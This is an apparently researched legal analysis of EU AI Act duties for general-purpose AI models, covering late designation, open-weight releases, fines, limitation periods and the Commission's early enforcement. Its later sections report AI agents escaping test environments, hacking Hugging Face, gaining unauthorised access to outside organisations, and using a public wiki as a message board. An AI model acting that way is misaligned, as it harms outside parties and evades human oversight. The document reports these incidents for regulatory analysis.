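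A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative "prior to placing" the model on the Union market, according to Mishcon's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* page. If an American company released an open model in 2026 and learns of its designation in 2027, it has already missed that deadline and can only appoint a representative quickly.

Under Article 54, the representative must end its mandate, and tell the AI Office why, if it has reason to consider that the provider is breaching its duties. A newly designated provider will almost certainly have unfinished evaluations on the first day, so a representative that applied the rule strictly would have to resign immediately, and the AI Office would lose its contact in the Union. The representative could reasonably stay if the provider had a credible compliance plan that the AI Office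 knew about, although the Act does not expressly allow this.

### When the weights have been public for a year

Suppose a company publishes its model's weights on 1 February 2026 and learns exactly a year later that the Commission has designated the model on its own initiative. By then, thousands of people have downloaded it, and some have removed its safeguards. The company also offers the model through its own website.

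| Action | On the company's own servers | For downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model with and without its safeguards | Possible | Possible, and anyone else can do it too |
| Block dangerous questions and answers | Possible for every user | Possible only if whoever runs the copy agrees |
| Introduce a safer version | Possible for every user at once | The company can publish one, but users can keep the old one |
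| Monitor use | Possible within data protection law | Possible only through public sources and voluntary reports |
| Keep the weights secret | Too late | Too late |
| Stop supplying the model | Possible | The company can remove its own download, but copies remain |

If the company had never published the weights, it could do everything in the middle column and also protect the weights from theft. If it had given the weights only to a few business customers, it would at least know whom to contact, and its contracts might let it require those customers to install a safer version.

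The company with the public model can still do the paperwork, the evaluations and the risk assessment. To make the tests realistic, it should assume that a skilled user can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards. It can track incidents by monitoring public forums, software repositories and known malware, as Samwald and colleagues suggest.

The Code's security commitment ends once the weights are public. Article 55(1)(d) may still require some protection, because an attacker could replace the files on the official download page with a sabotaged version. The provider should secure the page and publish a digital fingerprint of the files so that users can check their copies.

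A complete recall is impossible because the company does not know where all the copies are and cannot delete them remotely. The Act defines the recall of an AI *system* as a measure "aiming to achieve" its return or the disabling of its use, which suggests that failing to retrieve every copy would not automatically be a breach. The definition does not mention models, but the same logic should apply to them.

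#### What proportionality would require

Under EU law, a measure that burdens a company must be suitable for its purpose and go no further than necessary. A duty to recover every copy would fail this test because it cannot achieve its purpose. But proportionality does not excuse the company from measures that would help. It could reasonably be expected to:

- remove the dangerous version from its own site and ask the main hosting services to do the same;
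- publish a safer version, together with filters that others can install;
- warn the businesses it knows are using the model; and
- tell the AI Office what the model can do, so that others can prepare.

How much the provider should do depends on how much difference it can make. Removing the model would achieve little if better ones are freely available. But if it is the best public model in a dangerous field such as virology, even a partial withdrawal could make it somewhat harder to obtain.

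The provider can also change the licence for future downloads. Before designation, an open-source provider might have hesitated to add broad restrictions because they could have disqualified it from the exemptions, but after designation it no longer has those exemptions. People who already have a copy can usually continue under the old terms, since many open-source licences are irrevocable.

Critics could object that this approach rewards companies for releasing weights before anyone can stop them. The objection is serious if the model was above the compute threshold at release. Its provider should have assessed the risks then, and it made recall impossible by releasing the weights, so being unable to recall them in 2027 does not excuse the missing assessment in 2026. The objection is weaker for the company in this example, because it had no extra duties when it published the weights.

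The Code provides no good solution for a company that concludes that the risks of the public copies are unacceptable. The company's Model Report is supposed to explain why the risks are acceptable, and Measure 4.2 directs the company not to proceed until they are. The honest course is for the company to report that the risks are unacceptable, describe what it has done and state what it cannot control.

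### Companies that built products on the model

Designation does not impose Article 55 duties on a company that only uses the model in its product. A bank that runs a chat assistant on a newly designated model does not have to test that model for biological risks, though it may have other duties under the Act as the provider or user of an AI *system*.

Designation also affects companies that build products on the model. The provider may add filters, alter the model's behaviour or restrict some functions, and any of these changes could break a customer's product. The provider may also ask customers for more information about how they use the model, and must make it easier for them to report incidents. Companies that depend on a widely used model should check whether their contracts entitle them to notice of such changes and whether they could switch to another model.

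If the model was open-source, designation entitles downstream providers to documentation that the model's provider previously did not have to write. If the provider neglects its duties, they can complain in any official EU language through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Complainants must identify themselves and explain why they count as downstream providers.

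Some downstream companies could face the duties themselves. If a developer outside the EU clearly prohibits the use of its model in the Union, but a European company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the European Commission would treat the European company as the model's provider. If the Commission later designated the model, that company would have to comply with Article 55, possibly without any help from the developer. A developer could not pass on its duties by banning European use after designation, because it would already have placed the model on the Union market.

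### Companies that modified the model

Most companies that fine-tune a model stay below the one-third threshold. The original provider should account for these smaller modifications in its own assessment. The European Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications change the systemic risk, which implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. After release, the provider can also examine popular modified versions directly.

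A company's position is less certain if it passed the one-third test before the designation. Suppose the original model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, another company used 2 × 10^24 more to modify it in June 2026, and the Commission designated the original in February 2027. The second company is the provider of a modified model with a total of 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Under paragraph 70 of the Guidelines, the presumption of high-impact capabilities covers a modified model only if the original "has been classified" as posing systemic risk. The original had not been classified in June 2026, so the presumption should not apply, and the Commission would have to designate the modified model separately.

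If the company makes the same modification after February 2027, the presumption applies and it must notify the Commission. Its documentation under Article 53 can be limited to its own changes. The Guidelines do not limit its Article 55 duties in the same way, so it will need to assess the whole modified model. This is reasonable because a modification can make an ability the original model already had much more dangerous. The company may need the original provider's test results to do this assessment well, but the Act does not clearly entitle it to the full Model Report. The Code encourages providers to cooperate with companies that modify their models, but does not require them to hand over the report.

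## What can happen to a provider that did not notify, and what has the Commission done so far?

If a provider intentionally or negligently failed to notify the Commission about a systemic-risk model, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. By 6 December 2026, the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, but there were no public reports of a fine, an order or a designation.

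### How high a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds for fining a provider: infringing the relevant provisions of the Act, failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to carry out a measure the Commission requested, and refusing access to a model for an evaluation. A missed notification and a missing risk assessment both fall under the first ground. A provider that understates its training computation when the Commission asks about it commits a separate infringement, and the Commission can fine it for that even without proving that the model belonged in the systemic-risk class.

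The 3% applies to turnover in the preceding financial year. It equals the fixed amount of €15 million at a turnover of €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million | 75% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion | 3% |

For infringements concerning AI *systems*, Article 99 caps fines on small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the two amounts. Article 101 has no such rule, so a small model provider has to rely on the requirement that fines be proportionate. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

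Fines are likely to be well below the ceiling. In April 2025, the Commission fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act, or roughly 0.1% of the company's turnover, when the ceiling was 10%.

Article 101 does not specify which year is the "preceding" one. In competition cases it is normally the last full year before the decision. On that basis, a start-up that failed to notify when its turnover was €50 million could be fined up to €150 million if its turnover had grown to €5 billion by the year before the fine. It is also unclear whether a subsidiary's maximum fine depends on its own turnover or, as in competition law, on that of its whole group.

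Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which build up until a company complies, but its first paragraph lets the Commission impose only fines. A provider told to pay a daily penalty could therefore argue that the Act gives no legal basis for it.

### When is a misjudgement negligent?

The Act does not define negligence. In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company acts intentionally or negligently if it cannot have been unaware that its conduct was anti-competitive, even if it did not realise that it was breaking the law. Mistaken advice from a lawyer was no excuse. The Court applied a similar test to data protection fines in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023). If it applies a similar test to the AI Act, a provider will be negligent when it could not have been unaware that it was failing to meet its duties.

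The company in the opening example would probably be negligent. It left synthetic data out of its estimate, although the Commission had told providers to include it, in an annex published three months before the release. The company would have a better defence if it had made reasonable checks but a contractor had generated the data and supplied false records.

By contrast, it would be hard to call a provider negligent if its careful, documented estimate was too low by less than the 30% the Commission accepts.

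*Schenker* does not protect a company that relied on its own lawyers' advice. The provider of the distilled model is in a better position because it relied on footnotes in the Guidelines, which were issued by the Commission, the same institution that imposes the fine.

An honest error becomes an intentional breach if an engineer tells management that the total was wrong and the company stays silent. Notifying at once ends the breach and should reduce the fine, but it does not erase the earlier failure to notify.

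### Can the Commission fine breaches from the first year?

Article 101 began to apply on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. Under paragraph 115 of the Guidelines, the Commission will fine providers that are not fully compliant on that date.

Suppose a provider should have notified its model in October 2025 but did so only in July 2026, by which time it had also completed its evaluations. It would have been in breach for nine months but would face no fine under the Commission's approach. The ban on retroactive penalties would also rule out a fine.

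If the breach continued past that date, the Commission should not count the earlier months toward its duration, but it could use documents from those months to show that the provider knew about its duties.

This approach assumes that a missed notification is a continuing breach. A provider could dispute that by citing *Marine Harvest* (2020), in which a company had completed a takeover without first notifying the Commission. The Court of Justice treated the failure to notify as an infringement committed at a single moment, while the breach of the separate ban on completing a merger without approval continued over time. If a failure to notify under Article 52(1) is also committed at a single moment, the provider of the larger model in the earlier example committed its infringement when it missed the deadline of 15 September 2025, and the Commission could never fine it for the missing notice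 because fines did not yet apply on that date.

The Commission could reply that a company must notify a merger before completing it, so the chance to comply disappears once the deal is done. Article 52(1), by contrast, requires notice "without delay", and a late notice is still useful because it tells the Commission that the model exists. This reply seems convincing, but the question is unsettled. Even if the provider won on this point, it would gain little in practice, because its failure to assess the model's risks under Article 55 continues for as long as it supplies the model without an assessment. The Commission can fine that breach from August 2026 onwards.

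### How long the Commission has

The European Commission can fine a provider within five years of the conduct or, if the conduct continues or is repeated, within five years of the day it ends. The Commission set this limitation period in its implementing regulation of July 2026. The Act doesn't set one, though recital 169, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, says that fines should be subject to appropriate limitation periods.

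The five-year period restarts whenever the Commission takes a step in its investigation, such as requesting information, asking for access to the model, inviting the provider to a structured dialogue or opening proceedings. The total cannot exceed ten years, and time spent in the EU courts does not count.

For example, if a provider ends its breach in June 2027, the Commission normally has until June 2032 to fine it. A request for information in March 2030 would extend this to March 2035, and further requests could extend it to June 2037 at the latest. If a missed notification counts as a single event, the five-year period would instead run from the missed deadline.

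The Commission can close proceedings without a fine. It can reopen them later if it relied on incomplete or misleading information or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. For example, it could reopen a case that it dropped because the provider understated its training computation.

### Orders to restrict or recall a model

A fine does not make a model safer, but the Commission can also demand changes. The European Commission's *Article 93* page describes the measures as requests, although ignoring one can lead to a fine. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission can ask a provider to:

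- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the ordinary duties and the rules on representatives;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has given rise to serious and substantiated concern about it; or
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission's power to demand compliance does not cover Article 55, which sets the extra duties for systemic-risk models. If a provider skips a required assessment, the Commission cannot simply order it to carry one out. It can fine the provider, or evaluate the model itself and then demand specific safeguards. The power does not cover the notification duty in Article 52 either, but that matters less because the Commission can designate a model that its provider failed to notify.

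The only express condition on the Commission's power to restrict or recall a model is that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the Commission could recall a model more easily than it could demand a filter. A court would be unlikely to accept that, because the principle of proportionality would require evidence of a danger that milder measures could not address.

If the Commission tested the larger model and found that it gives detailed help with dangerous pathogens, it could require the provider to block such answers. If the blocks failed, it could require the provider to limit the model to vetted users, and to withdraw it from the EU market only if that failed too. If the tests found nothing serious, the missed notification could still justify a fine, but probably not a withdrawal.

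Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make these commitments binding and close the matter. This option is for providers of models "with systemic risk" (ai-act-law.eu), so a company that disputes its model's classification might have to accept the classification, at least for the settlement, to get a binding agreement.

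#### Interim measures

Under Article 5(3) of its implementing regulation, the European Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act covers. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that a breach appears likely at first sight.

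Because the power requires an infringement, the Commission could use it on a model classified late if the provider should have notified and assessed the model long ago. Using it against the provider of a popular model below the compute threshold would be much harder, because that provider has no extra duties to breach until the model is designated.

A provider could also challenge the Commission's power to make interim orders. Article 101(6) allows the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine, but an implementing act cannot add powers to the legislation it implements. The Commission would say that it is only organising the use of its existing power to restrict or withdraw models under Article 93. The objection is serious because Article 93 does not mention interim orders, but no court has ruled on it.

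### The first enforcement steps

*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from the scientific panel during the year before it could investigate. The plan had little effect because the panel had no members until June 2026.

The European Commission's enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026. Its press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), mentions risks to European cybersecurity and AI acting outside human control among the Commission's concerns. It also announces that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, will advise the AI Office on testing models.

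The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on Monday 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, as saying that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, so the date of 29 August given elsewhere cannot be right.

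Some of the requests concerned safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. It did not write to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

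Mätzler mentions that the AI Office sent additional questions about Article 55. The Office must therefore have had a working view of which providers belong in the systemic-risk class, although it had not published that view.

#### September: recalls and access to Mythos 5

In early September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission then said that OpenAI had submitted an incident report about this, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, although Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay.

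On 11 September, Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Article 93 already allows this, and he did not announce an order against any model. But Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised recalls publicly in connection with specific incidents.

The Commission also declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU. This matters because a provider's duties depend on whether it has placed the model on the Union market. A company that offers its most powerful model only to selected partners outside the EU could argue that it has no duties under the Act for that model yet.

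The EU had struggled to get access to one such restricted model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported on 10 September that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could now use the model, which Anthropic had released to selected partners three months earlier. Critics of the Commission can reasonably cite this delay, since a model can cause harm within days. But ENISA is not the AI Office, and its access was not a formal evaluation under Article 92, for which the AI Office can now demand access.

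### The dispute over laboratory incidents

The Commission's most advanced case concerns models that escaped during tests. Last summer, an OpenAI agent got out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In a separate incident, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reported that Virkkunen argued the same day that the EU's existing rules were adequate for rogue agents.

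Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported that the AI Office had found that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient and had sent them formal requests.

Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activities that take place before a model is placed on the market. Commission officials, however, reportedly believe the exemption stops protecting a test once it affects people outside the laboratory (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

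For unreleased models, the wording of Article 2(8) favours the companies, because it does not mention effects. But the exemption cannot cover everything that happens before release, because providers often have to notify the Commission of a model while it is still in training, and that rule would make little sense otherwise.

The exemption is much less useful for a model that is already on the market. Faisal names Claude Opus 4.7 as one of the models involved in Anthropic's incidents. If Anthropic had released it in the EU before the test, the test did not take place "prior to" its placing on the market. The Commission also takes a broad view of a model's lifecycle, so the provider cannot easily claim that testing an update to a released model is research on an unreleased one.

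In November, the Commission asked both companies for further details on the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The case is about risk assessment and security, and nothing in the reports suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic failed to notify the Commission of a model.

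### No known designation and no public list

As of 6 December 2026, there was no public report that the Commission had designated any model under Article 52 or published the list of systemic-risk models required by Article 52(6). The Commission could have sent a provider a decision without announcing it, so the lack of reports does not prove that no model has been designated. It is stronger evidence that the list has not been published, because a published list would be much harder to miss.

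The lack of designations is not very surprising. The Commission needs to designate a model only if its provider did not report it or if it qualifies under Annex XIII, and the Commission had little means of investigating such models until August 2026. Since then, the laboratory incidents have taken up much of its attention. Staff numbers may be another reason. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that fewer than a third of the AI Office's employees worked on AI safety.

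The missing list of models with systemic risk is harder to explain, because it should include models that providers notified themselves. The AI Office sent some companies questions about Article 55, and OpenAI has filed an incident report, so at least one model evidently belongs on the list. The Commission may be waiting until it has settled disputed cases or checked which models count as separate. But it could publish the undisputed entries now and add others later.

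Article 52(6) sets no deadline, which makes the delay difficult to challenge in court. Under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a member state or the European Parliament could call on the Commission to publish the list and sue if it took no position within two months. A business that builds on a model would probably lack standing, because the list is not a decision addressed to it.

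Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, called on the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations, and urged the EU to develop the capacity to verify those declarations, including figures for computation.

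This criticism applies to late classification. A provider that understates its training computation can in practice avoid the extra duties until someone checks. The Commission can now demand the training records, but it first needs a reason to suspect a model that its provider says is below the threshold.
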